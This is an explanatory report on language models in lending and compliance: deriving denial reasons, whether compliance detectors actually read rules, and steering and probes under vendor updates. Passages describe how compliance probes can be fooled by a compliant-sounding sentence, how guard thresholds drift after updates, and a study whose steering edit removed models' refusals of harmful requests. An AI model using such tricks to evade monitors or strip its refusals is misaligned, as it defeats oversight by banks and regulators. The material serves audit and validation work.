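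These rules don't fit a language model well, because it has no separate points for each factor, and the commentary's alternative, a "judgmental" system, assumes that a person reviewed the file. Some lenders will also combine a model with human review. If the model rejects the weakest applications and sends borderline ones to a loan officer, the reasons for rejecting a borderline application have to come from both stages, so the lender needs a record of what the model contributed as well as the officer's notes.

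### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 covered notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms. A year later, its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from the Bureau's sample checklist if those reasons didn't accurately describe why they refused credit. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and says lawyers can still use withdrawn guidance in consumer lawsuits.

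The withdrawal leaves the regulation's requirement for specific, accurate reasons in force, because the circulars advised enforcement agencies on existing law. The April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, which removed the disparate impact test, don't appear to have changed that requirement either. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a summary by Congress's audit office, lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none on notices.

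Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, wrote that the Bureau issued a newer circular on this subject, Circular 2026-03, in May, but no other source appears to confirm it. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to mortgage lenders. The reported circular's number and subject closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a lender should get the text from the Bureau before relying on it.

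### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too weak.

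The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If a company argues that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

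A US lender can give "existing debts" as a reason in its notice without further explanation. Following the Court's suggestion would also mean telling the customer whether lower debts would have changed the decision.

### Turning ablations into reasons

To derive reasons for a denial from a model's internal activations, an engineer computes a direction in those activations for each concept that might affect the decision, such as existing debts or time in the current job. She then edits the activations along one direction at a time and measures the margin, which is the model's score for "approve" minus its score for "deny".

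The engineer can use the midpoint edit from the previous section, but change the target to the concept's average level among applicants the model only just approved, rather than removing the concept completely. She subtracts the margin before the edit from the margin after it to get the concept's effect, then ranks the concepts by effect.

Using the average for applicants who just passed as the target has a legal advantage. On an ordinary scorecard, replacing an applicant's points for a factor with that average raises the total by exactly the applicant's shortfall on that factor, so ranking factors by the increase matches the commentary's first method. For a language model this is only an analogy, but it gives the lender a better argument than an arbitrary target would.

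The following numbers are invented. A model refuses a car loan with a margin of −0.8, and an engineer tests three concepts.

| Concepts edited | New margin | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | | Deny |
| Time in job | −0.4 | +0.4 | Deny |
| Existing debts | −0.6 | +0.2 | Deny |
| Missed payments | −0.7 | +0.1 | Deny |
| Debts and missed payments | +0.3 | +1.1 | Approve |
| All three | +0.7 | +1.5 | Approve |

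Time in job has the largest effect when each factor is edited alone. But the separate effects of editing debts and missed payments add up to only 0.3, while editing both together has an effect of 1.1. Either one is nearly enough for the model to refuse the loan, so removing just one changes little. Editing time in job along with one of them still leaves a refusal, at −0.2 or −0.3. Only the combinations that include both debts and missed payments lead to approval.

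A notice that gave "time in job" as the main reason would be badly misleading. With three concepts, the lender could list them all, but with 20, a pair like this could fall outside the top four and the notice would omit principal reasons. Testing every pair of 20 concepts takes 190 more runs, which is manageable for one refusal but requires a lot of computing for thousands.

Labarta and colleagues' tool narrows the list faster. It multiplies each feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes with that feature, which estimates the effects of many features without a separate run for each. An engineer could then ablate only the highest-ranked ones. The estimate is also likely to underrate overlapping concepts, because a small change in debts has little effect while the missed payments are still there.

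### Whether the reasons are good enough

Unlike the model's own written explanation, an ablation shows how the decision changes when a direction is removed from the model's activations. But the result depends on how accurately that direction represents the concept. A direction labelled "existing debts" may also contain information about age or neighbourhood, and the lender would then wrongly attribute their effects to debts. As with any steering vector, the lender should check that each label is accurate and compare the effect of each edit with that of random directions of the same size.

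The list of concepts may also be incomplete. SAE features failed to isolate race in the Bank of England's mortgage experiment, so a ranking built from them would have omitted race even if it affected the decision. Editing every listed concept at once is a partial check. If the model still refuses, something outside the list is contributing to the refusal. If it approves, as in the example, the listed concepts are enough to explain the refusal, but others may also have contributed.

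The reasons also need to be repeatable. Running the same calculation twice on the same software should give nearly the same answer, but the answer should also stay nearly the same if someone lists the applicant's details in another order or builds the directions from different examples. Suppose each effect in the table varied across such repeats with a standard deviation of 0.15. The gap between time in job and debts is 0.2, so debts would rank above time in job in about one repeat in six. Two people with almost identical applications could then receive different reasons. The lender should fix the layer, the target and the examples in advance, so that an engineer can't try several settings and keep the most presentable result.

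Feature labels can also be too vague to serve as reasons. One feature that the Barclays analysts steered was labelled "concepts related to credit ratings and financial recovery", and a refused applicant would learn almost nothing from that. People use notices to correct errors and to decide what to do before they apply again, although the law doesn't require a reason they can act on. A lender would have to trace the concept back to something in the file, such as two missed payments in March. Picking the closest phrase from a standard list would repeat the practice that the 2023 circular warned against, and the commentary still requires an accurate description.

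If the lender steers the model in live use, it has to run these tests with the steering on. Suppose a vector meant to make the model more cautious lowers this applicant's margin from +0.1 to −0.8. The vector changed the decision, but citing a cautious setting in the notice would amount to citing internal policy. The lender would have to find out which facts about the applicant the vector made the model weigh more heavily.

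### What Shapley values add

The standard tool for ranking reasons in machine learning comes from game theory. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, give the basic equation:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + …

The model's output is a baseline, φ₀, plus one Shapley value for each factor. In the car loan example, editing debts adds 0.2 if done before editing missed payments and 1.0 if done after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. Missed payments gets 0.5 in the same way, and time in job gets 0.4 because it adds that amount in any order. The three values add up to the full change of 1.5. Time in job ranked first in the single ablations but ranks last by Shapley value, and the Shapley ranking is much closer to the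 truth for this applicant.

Shapley values can still mislead applicants. An applicant who sees a value of 0.6 for debt may think that paying off the debts would nearly close the gap of 0.8, but it would raise the margin by only 0.2. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from 8 with three factors to 1,024 with 10 and more than a million with 20, so software usually estimates the values. Many combinations may be unrealistic, such as a large debt with no monthly payments.

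The estimates can be unstable. Uddin and Aziz tested them on fraud detection with 590,540 card transactions, recalculating each model's ranking of factors on 30 random samples. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the rankings was 0.99 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, and 0.50 for a neural network that reads transactions in sequence. When they applied two estimators to that neural network, the rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. A third model had perfectly stable rankings, but they described its behaviour less faithfully than XGBoost's did, so a lender can't assume a reason is correct because it is repeatable.

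XGBoost and the sequential network also made errors at similar rates, but their rankings of factors were not significantly correlated. The network's unreliable estimates may explain part of this. Still, a lender that replaces its model with an equally accurate one may give applicants different reasons.

### Changing the application instead

A lender can get much the same information without concept directions or access to the model's activations. It can change one entry on the application, for example by cutting debts from $24,000 to $12,000, and run the model again. This gives a reason in terms the applicant already knows, and it is close to the kind of explanation the EU Court suggested. If the lender uses entries typical of applicants it only just approved, the method is also close to the one in the commentary.

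Editing the application and rerunning the model has limits. The lender would still have to change debts and missed payments together to discover that they overlap. Some edits make the file inconsistent, for example by halving the total debt but leaving the monthly payments unchanged. And where the important information is in free text, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment, there may be no single entry to change. Ablation is most useful in these free-text cases. It could suggest that the model reacted to job insecurity, and staff could then rewrite the relevant sentences and check whether the decision changes.

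The number of model runs depends on what the lender wants to find. Changing 12 entries on an application one at a time takes 12 runs. Searching for the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval can take far more. A participant interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) called it "a very expensive search if it's a big model".

State law may also favour working with the application's own data. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and to let them correct mistakes. A ranked list of internal concepts would not meet that requirement.

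### What practitioners want from an explanation

Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, mostly in Europe, between April and November 2025. They asked them each to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Accuracy and compliance emerged as conditions a system had to meet before anything else mattered. One consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system with no explainability would not get approval. The sample is small and the researchers used the rankings mainly to start discussion, so the interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how common each view is.

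Several participants found that colleagues couldn't use Shapley values. One showed plots of the values to a bank's business team, who were used to regression coefficients and didn't understand the plots, so the participant translated the results by hand. That participant's credit model used signals such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. A US lender that refused someone mainly because of their login frequency would have to disclose that reason, even if it looked strange. Another participant used a language model to put Shapley values into plain words, which makes them easier to read but adds a step where the explanation can go wrong.

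Labarta and colleagues studied how eight machine learning researchers and engineers judged interventions when repairing image models. Before steering the models, two participants expressed strong trust, which they based on the explanation's plausibility. After steering, six based their trust on how the model responded. All eight saw the explanations before steering, so practice may account for some of the change. Three wanted wider testing before they would trust a correction, and three worried that changing one feature would disturb others.

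Seven of the eight worked mainly by suppressing features they suspected, which misses the overlapping reasons in the car loan example. Only two tried strengthening a feature. A lender's staff would probably work the same way, so the procedure for writing notices should require them to test combinations of features.

Half of the participants said the written descriptions of features were confusing, although most found the example images helpful. An applicant refused a loan would get only the written description. Before using any of these methods, a lender should show draft notices to people outside the bank and ask them what they think the reason for the refusal was.

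## Compliance verdicts that do not change when the rule does

Firms also use language models to check documents against regulations. A hospital might ask a model whether a clinic broke a privacy rule by emailing test results to a patient's employer, then keep the verdict as evidence that it enforces the rule. The verdict is good evidence only if it depends on the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, October 2026) reported that deleting, replacing or reversing the rule changed only 1% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. This may be largely because the facts of the case usually made the answer obvious, so the models seldom needed the rule.

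### Changing the rule and keeping the case

The researchers, from Lexsi Labs, took 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a public collection whose labels come from regulators' enforcement texts. The cases cover 20 domains, including EU data protection, US health privacy, money laundering and the content policies of online platforms. Each model received a rule and a case and answered "Compliant" or "Non-compliant".

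The researchers then kept the case and altered the rule. They deleted it, swapped it for a rule from another domain, or negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They call their measure Output Compliance Sensitivity (OCS):

OCS = 1 if V(d, R) ≠ V(d, R′), and 0 otherwise

V is the model's verdict, d is the case, R is the original rule and R′ is the altered rule. The average over many cases is the share of verdicts that changed.

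| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed when deleted | Changed when swapped | Changed when negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

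Negating a rule gives results that are easier to interpret than deleting it, because nobody can say whether a case complies with a missing rule. A firm that obeyed "must delete the data within 90 days" has usually broken "must not delete the data within 90 days", so a model that followed the text would reverse most of its verdicts. The four general-purpose models reversed 6% to 14% of theirs.

Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier that Meta trained on a fixed list of 14 kinds of harmful content. The researchers put the regulation where that list normally goes, and the model answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time, with 51% accuracy. This result is a good reason not to use a safety filter to check compliance, but it is weak evidence about models built to check compliance.

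### Cases that can be decided without the rule

A company that sold patients' records without asking them has probably broken the rule, however the rule is worded. If most cases are like this, a model can ignore the rule and still be right. The accuracy figures for Qwen2.5-7B support this reading, since deleting the rule turned 94 correct verdicts into errors but corrected about 110 wrong ones.

Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the verdicts that were right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these, less than 5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of them, and all 49 of Llama Guard's. The general-purpose models seem to respond to the rule in cases they get wrong without it.

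This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers chose cases whose verdict had already changed once, so many were probably close calls that any edit could tip. If the new verdicts had been unrelated to the old ones, roughly 70% would still have changed, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded the rate expected on that assumption. Llama Guard's expected rate was 100% because all 49 verdicts went back to its usual answer, "compliant". Negating the rule changed only 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts in this group, although negation applied to just 31 to 53 cases per model. The models may have responded more to the presence of a relevant rule than to whether it required or prohibited the conduct.

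The prompt also included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about two sentences. If the duty or an exception came later, no model could have used it. If the first "must" came later, the negated prompt may have been identical to the original. A firm's checker would normally receive the full rule, so these figures may understate how much rules affect verdicts in practice.

Results also vary with the task. Llama-3.3-70B was 79% accurate on ContractNLI, which tests whether a contract supports or contradicts a statement, and altering the statement changed 32% of the model's verdicts. A bank would have to use its own rules and documents to measure how sensitive a model's verdicts are to changes in the rules.

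### The internal signal and the steering test

A model might register the new rule internally but suppress its effect just before answering. An engineer could then perhaps recover it. To look for this, the researchers used a probe called the Internal Compliance Score (ICS). Its direction, u, is a difference of averages, compliant cases minus violations, scaled to length one. With h as the activation at the last token,

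ICS = h·u

ICS-delta = |ICS(d, R) − ICS(d, R′)|

In the four general-purpose models, changing the rule moved the score on average by 13% to 23% of its average size. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average change was 0.58 and the average size was 4.56. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the rule has a limited effect along this direction, but note that the model may represent the rule elsewhere.

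But even a small percentage change can matter. Suppose compliant cases average 5.0, violations average 4.2, and the threshold is halfway between them at 4.6. A change of 0.58 is only 13% of the usual size, but it is enough to move an average case across the threshold. It is more useful to compare the change with the gap between compliant cases and violations, but that gap can't be calculated from the reported percentages.

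The researchers then steered two Llama models by adding αu at the same layer, where a positive α pushes towards "compliant". They tested two groups of cases, defined by Llama-3.3-70B's earlier verdicts. In the "insensitive" group, no alteration had changed the verdict, and in the "sensitive" group, at least two alterations had. The table gives accuracy at each steering coefficient.

| Model | Cases | −1 | −0.5 | 0 (unsteered) | 0.5 | 1 |
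|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insensitive | 92.3% | 92.5% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sensitive | 79.7% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 82.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Insensitive | 91.7% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Sensitive | 73.3% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 79.2% | 78.7% |

No steering setting was significantly better than leaving the model unsteered. Four were worse at the usual 5% level, but with 16 comparisons the threshold should be about 0.3%. The lowest p-value was 0.44%, so none of the four differences is significant after that correction.

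This test had little chance of making the models follow the rule. The vector is the same for every case and every rule, so adding it works much like moving a pass mark. A push towards "compliant" corrects some false alarms but makes the models miss some real violations, and it adds no information about what the rule requires. The researchers also measured accuracy rather than whether verdicts began to change with the rule. The edits were fairly small too, since a coefficient of 1 moves the score by 1, and the score's usual size is 4.56 in the smaller model and 3.31 in the larger.

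A prompt that supplied the full rule and told models to copy out the relevant clause before answering didn't significantly improve any of them either. Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 percentage points on the insensitive cases.

### An audit of compliance detectors

*Verdict Without the Rule* builds on an audit by the same group from two months earlier, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). That audit covered the probe and several guard models, which screen another model's inputs or outputs. An engineer can build the probe from as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating texts, plus some labelled examples for choosing the layer and the threshold.

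The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen compliant case ranks above a randomly chosen violation. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They built the probe on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, then rebuilt it with parts of the text missing or replaced.

| Text the model read | Average AUROC over 20 domains |
|---|---|
| Case and correct rule | 0.952 |
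| Case only | 0.955 |
| Case and a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule only | 0.563 |

The rule made no difference, a result the researchers call "rule blindness". A direction built to separate positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914 on the same task, so much of what the probe detects may be the tone in which people describe wrongdoing. Before the experiment, the researchers had set a target of beating all such simple methods in 12 of the 20 domains, and the probe beat them in 11.

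Existing benchmarks make this fault hard to see because a detector can do well on some of them without comparing the rule with the case. On four of the seven public compliance benchmarks in the audit, a classifier that only counted words scored about 0.90 or higher. These four included OmniCompliance, the source of the October cases, and AIReg-Bench, which human experts had labelled. On SafePyramid, the words of the rule were enough to predict the verdict without the conversation.

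Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of four questions that require the comparison. In one set, a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500. The rule allows this only below limits that differ for retail and institutional customers.

| Limits in the rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail $1,000, institutional $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
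| Retail $5,000, institutional $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that ignores the rule gives the same answer to both questions in a column, so it cannot get all four right. Random guessing would get all four right in about one set out of 16. The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.507 when it had to answer immediately and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. With step-by-step reasoning, it got all four answers right in 74% of a sample of 40 sets.

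Part of the problem may be that the probe reads the activations too early. If a model works out the comparison only while reasoning, its activations won't contain the comparison beforehand. Probes trained directly on the new questions did a little better in larger models, reaching 0.670 at best, so those models' activations contain some trace of the comparison. A useful next test would be to run a probe after the model has reasoned.

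The audit also covered a guard model designed to read custom policies. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) had trained it to cite the violated clause with each verdict so that auditors could check the verdict. It cited the right clause 91% to 95% of the time. But replacing that clause with one that allowed the conduct changed only 7% of its verdicts, while removing the clause changed 44.5%.

Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness in other models. When they removed only the violated rule, the guard DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for the general-purpose Qwen3-4B and 82% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. A correct clause number in a compliance file therefore doesn't prove that the model based its verdict on that clause.

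### Monitors that track a norm or a policy

Other researchers have found internal signals that depend on more than a suspicious tone. Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, wrote pairs of scenarios that contain the same private fact but differ in who hears it and why. In one pair, a doctor discusses a patient's depression with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. A probe trained on such pairs separated appropriate from inappropriate sharing on a different privacy benchmark with an AUROC of up to 0.84.

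Llama-3.1-8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of role-play scenarios. Wang and colleagues steered it with the sum of three directions, one each for the type of information, the recipient and the conditions of sharing. This cut disclosures to 5% or 0.5% (the paper gives both figures). On a benchmark drawn from laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, it cut disclosures from 18% to zero, while steering with a single privacy direction raised them to 65%. On the other privacy benchmark, however, the three-direction method raised Llama-2's disclosures from 24% to 43%.

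This is good evidence that a model can represent a norm that depends on context, and that steering can make it act on one. But the model had learned the norm in training, and the prompts contained no written rule, so a hospital with an unusual disclosure policy couldn't make the probe's verdicts match that policy by editing its text.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies a case closer to a written policy. The agents it tested could break a restriction on one item after correctly acting on a similar one. In two Qwen models, a probe still detected the restriction marking after the first action. A firm could use such a probe to block the forbidden step, but recognising a marking is much simpler than comparing a balance with the right limit.

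Another approach keeps the rule outside the model. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, trained a small network to detect 23 simple elements in a model's activations, such as threats, taxation and payment tools. Written formulas combine these elements. The formula for tax scams, for example, raises an alert if a conversation contains both "threaten" and "taxation". Editing a formula changes which conversations raise an alert, without retraining, and the log records which elements triggered each alert.

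Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on scams, hate speech and similar abuses, not on banking or health regulations. It scored at least 0.98 on nine kinds of misuse, though its false alarm rate was 8.8% on one of two collections of ordinary conversations. For the dormant account, a bank could detect "retail customer" and "simplified checks" this way, then use ordinary software to compare the balance with the limit.

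Better training examples can also help. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) found that probes for harmful requests scored above 0.99 on broad test data but only 0.70 to 0.86 on pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic. At its original threshold, the probe on one Llama model blocked 69 of 70 legitimate requests. Training on such pairs restored the probes' ability to distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in all three models that Schwarz tested this way.

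Developers of guard models have begun to use the same idea. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training a guard on the same content under different policies, with the content relabelled for each policy. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that pairs on either side of a policy's boundary were essential for teaching an image guard to adapt. Rule blindness may therefore result from how developers train and test detectors, rather than from a permanent limit.

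### What a compliance direction represents in an audit file

An audit file can accurately describe a compliance direction as the average difference in a named model's activations, at a named layer, between texts labeled compliant and texts labeled violations in a particular collection. The score ranks new cases by how closely they resemble each group. A bank could use that ranking to decide which cases its staff read first, but the evidence from Lexsi Labs doesn't support calling the score a measure of compliance with a particular rule.

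To support the stronger claim, the bank could write question sets for each of its rules, like the one about dormant accounts, and require the detector to get every question right in nearly all the sets. The bank should give the detector the full text of each rule and repeat the test whenever the rule changes.

The file should also record how easily the score can mislead. In the August audit, Sadhu and colleagues added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of cases that the probe had correctly flagged, and 72% of those cases then passed. Thresholds also didn't carry over reliably between domains. A threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate in one domain typically gave 7% in another, but sometimes more than 26%.

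The greatest practical risk comes when a regulator amends a rule. Suppose the limit for simplified checks on retail accounts falls from $5,000 to $1,000. The bank updates the rule in its system, but a detector that ignores the rule gives a $2,500 account the same score as before. Staff who rely on that score would keep approving simplified checks that the new rule forbids.

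## A model bought from a vendor: access, updates and repeatable outputs

A bank that uses a closed model over the internet can't steer its activations or see whether the vendor is steering them. For firms with access to the activations, a model update may weaken or reverse the effect of a steering vector, because engineers build each vector for one set of weights. Even without an update, a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, which makes an old decision hard to reproduce.

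### Three kinds of access

A firm that runs an open-weight model on servers it controls can document the most, because it holds the weights, the steering vector and the code, and decides when each one changes.

Other firms buy a product that exposes some internal controls, such as a list of named features with adjustable strengths. CTGT, Goodfire and Guide Labs, which makes a model called Steerling-8B, are among the companies working on this kind of control. The customer can record each setting and measure its effect, but the vendor may keep the direction and layer secret. A strength of 0.4 could have a different effect after the vendor retrains its features. The buyer should ask the vendor to compare the control with random directions and with a plain instruction. It should then test the control on its own questions, because vendors choose demonstrations that work.

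With a closed model, the vendor can read or edit activations without telling anyone. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites research that informed the use of misuse probes in public versions of Google's Gemini. Customers can't see those probes, which only read activations, and they couldn't see a steering vector either.

According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different answers, and provides an identifier called system_fingerprint to help them track changes. A bank can log this identifier and rerun its tests whenever the identifier changes. An unchanged identifier doesn't rule out steering, since a steering vector that was there from the start wouldn't alter it.

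| | Runs an open-weight model | Buys a product with internal controls | Uses a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm steer? | Yes | Through the vendor's settings | No |
| What it can record | The model, the edit and the software that runs them | Settings, product version, prompts, outputs | Prompts, outputs, times, model name, any identifier |
| What it may not know | The model's training data | Also the direction, layer and scaling | Also whether any steering is active |
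| Who decides on updates | The firm | Usually the vendor | The vendor |

### What US bank supervisors expect

The last section of SR 26-2 covers products a bank buys, "including data, parameter values, or complete models". A steering vector bought on its own would fit "parameter values" well, but the guidance excludes the generative models that most vectors steer.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. They consider it sound practice for a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep comparing the model's results with actual outcomes. The bank can hire outsiders to validate the product.

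The agencies advise banks to document, justify and evaluate customisations of a vendor's product, and a bank could apply that advice to the product's controls for steering the model's activations. For a feature that makes an assistant more cautious, the bank could record the setting and its start date, explain why a written instruction wasn't enough, and compare decisions with the feature on and off. It can't do any of this for steering that the vendor applies without the bank's knowledge.

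A second text covers vendors of every kind, from software companies to call centres. On 11 September 2026 the three bank agencies and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance to replace their 2023 guidance on third-party risk. They have extended the comment deadline to 16 December and will rescind the 2023 guidance once they finish the new version, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

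The proposed guidance would be non-binding and less detailed than the current text. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it would have banks concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship is higher-risk if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or if disruption is materially likely and could materially harm the bank's finances. This would probably include a relationship with a vendor whose model refuses loans and supplies the reasons, but not one with a vendor whose model drafts birthday emails to customers.

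The agencies also recognise that a young technology company may be unable to share some of the information a bank requests, and would let the bank decide that other factors make up for this. A bank that uses a closed model could point to its own weekly tests and to a contract that requires notice of any change in steering. The bank could tell from the tests that decisions had shifted, but not why. Sharing the tests among several banks would reduce the cost, and the proposal mentions consortiums for managing third-party risk. Morrison Foerster stresses that a bank would remain liable for what its vendors do when they perform regulated banking activities.

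### Whether a vector survives fine-tuning

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) successfully applied vectors built on Meta's Llama-2 chat model to two related models, Vicuna and a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for Chinese. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found larger losses when it swapped vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning between versions of the same model. One swap between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept only 28% of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors.

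Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering edits permanently into the weights of five models and then fine-tuned them. One edit stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and the other made their answers shorter. The researchers measured how much of each effect survived:

P = (base − fine-tuned) / (base − steered)

In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate was 96% before steering, 1% after it, and 51% after fine-tuning on example answers. P, the share of the effect that survived, is therefore 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%. The average across the five models was 31%. For steering toward shorter answers, the average was 73%. Three Llama models kept the whole effect, Qwen3-14B kept 29%, and SOLAR-10.7B kept none. A second kind of fine-tuning, which rewards answers that a scoring model rates highly, preserved nearly all of both effects.

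Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit in the weights, even where the behaviour had largely returned. An auditor who compared the files would therefore conclude that the steering was intact. Only a test of the model's answers could show that it had stopped working.

About 0.1% of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, which may have been enough to bring refusals back. A bank that fine-tunes its mortgage assistant on old call transcripts could weaken its referral vector in the same way if some of those calls show staff answering borderline questions themselves. Glass and colleagues didn't test vectors that an engineer adds while the model runs, so the effect on those could be larger or smaller. Their advice to revalidate after further training is sensible in both cases.

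### Quantisation and moving thresholds

Firms often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Steering still appears to work fairly well afterwards. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) built steering vectors to reduce toxic language on two small models at full precision, then applied them to 4-bit versions. The transferred vectors worked about as well as vectors rebuilt on the compressed models. The results do not rule out some loss, as toxicity could be up to 14% higher than after ordinary steering.

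Compression may damage the model more than the steering vector. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) rebuilt vectors on 4-bit versions of four models, and the new vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals (cosines of 0.945 to 0.990). But 4-bit compression alone cut Mistral-7B's score on mathematical word problems from 54.5% to 36.5%. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, can miss damage to SAE features. It does not establish whether that damage affects steering.

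If a system uses a probe to decide when to steer, a model update can also make it steer too often. Shire and Kim set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then used the same probe on an updated version of the model. In the worst of 18 tests, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On 10,000 harmless questions, that is about 1,510 false alarms instead of 101, and a bank that had tied its referral vector to the probe would steer every conversation flagged by mistake.

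The probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. In all the tests with this threshold, its AUROC changed by at most 0.0058, so a validator who checked only the ranking would have approved the update. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false alarms back to about 1%. But some updates also worsen the ranking, which a new threshold can't repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that small fine-tuning updates to Qwen2.5-3B lowered probes' AUROC by roughly 8 to 10 points out of 100.

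### Moving to a different model

A vector from one model usually can't be used unchanged in another, because their activations may differ in length and in how they arrange information. Even models with the same design can arrange information differently. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that a vector moved between small models trained from different random starting points can have the opposite effect.

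The two-number mortgage assistant shows how this can happen. Suppose a retrained version stores the same information with the signs reversed, so it refers the customer when the total falls below −4. A borderline question now produces (−1.5, −1.5), a total of −3, which is 1 short of a referral. Adding (1, 0.5), half of the old vector, raises the total to −1.5, which is 2.5 short. The bank's file would still list the edit as increasing referrals.

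*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how engineers can learn a map that translates steering vectors and probes from one model to another. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that changed the language of a model's answers transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B well for some languages and poorly for others. A bank can usually avoid unreliable transfer by building a new vector for the new model.

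### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so many people assume its answers are repeatable.

The scores themselves can vary slightly, however, because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 100.8, which it would round to 101.

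Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software picks an order of addition to suit the batch size. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting numerical difference can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks first. The model then builds on the new token, so the rest of the answer may change too. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer to one prompt changed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of eight, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

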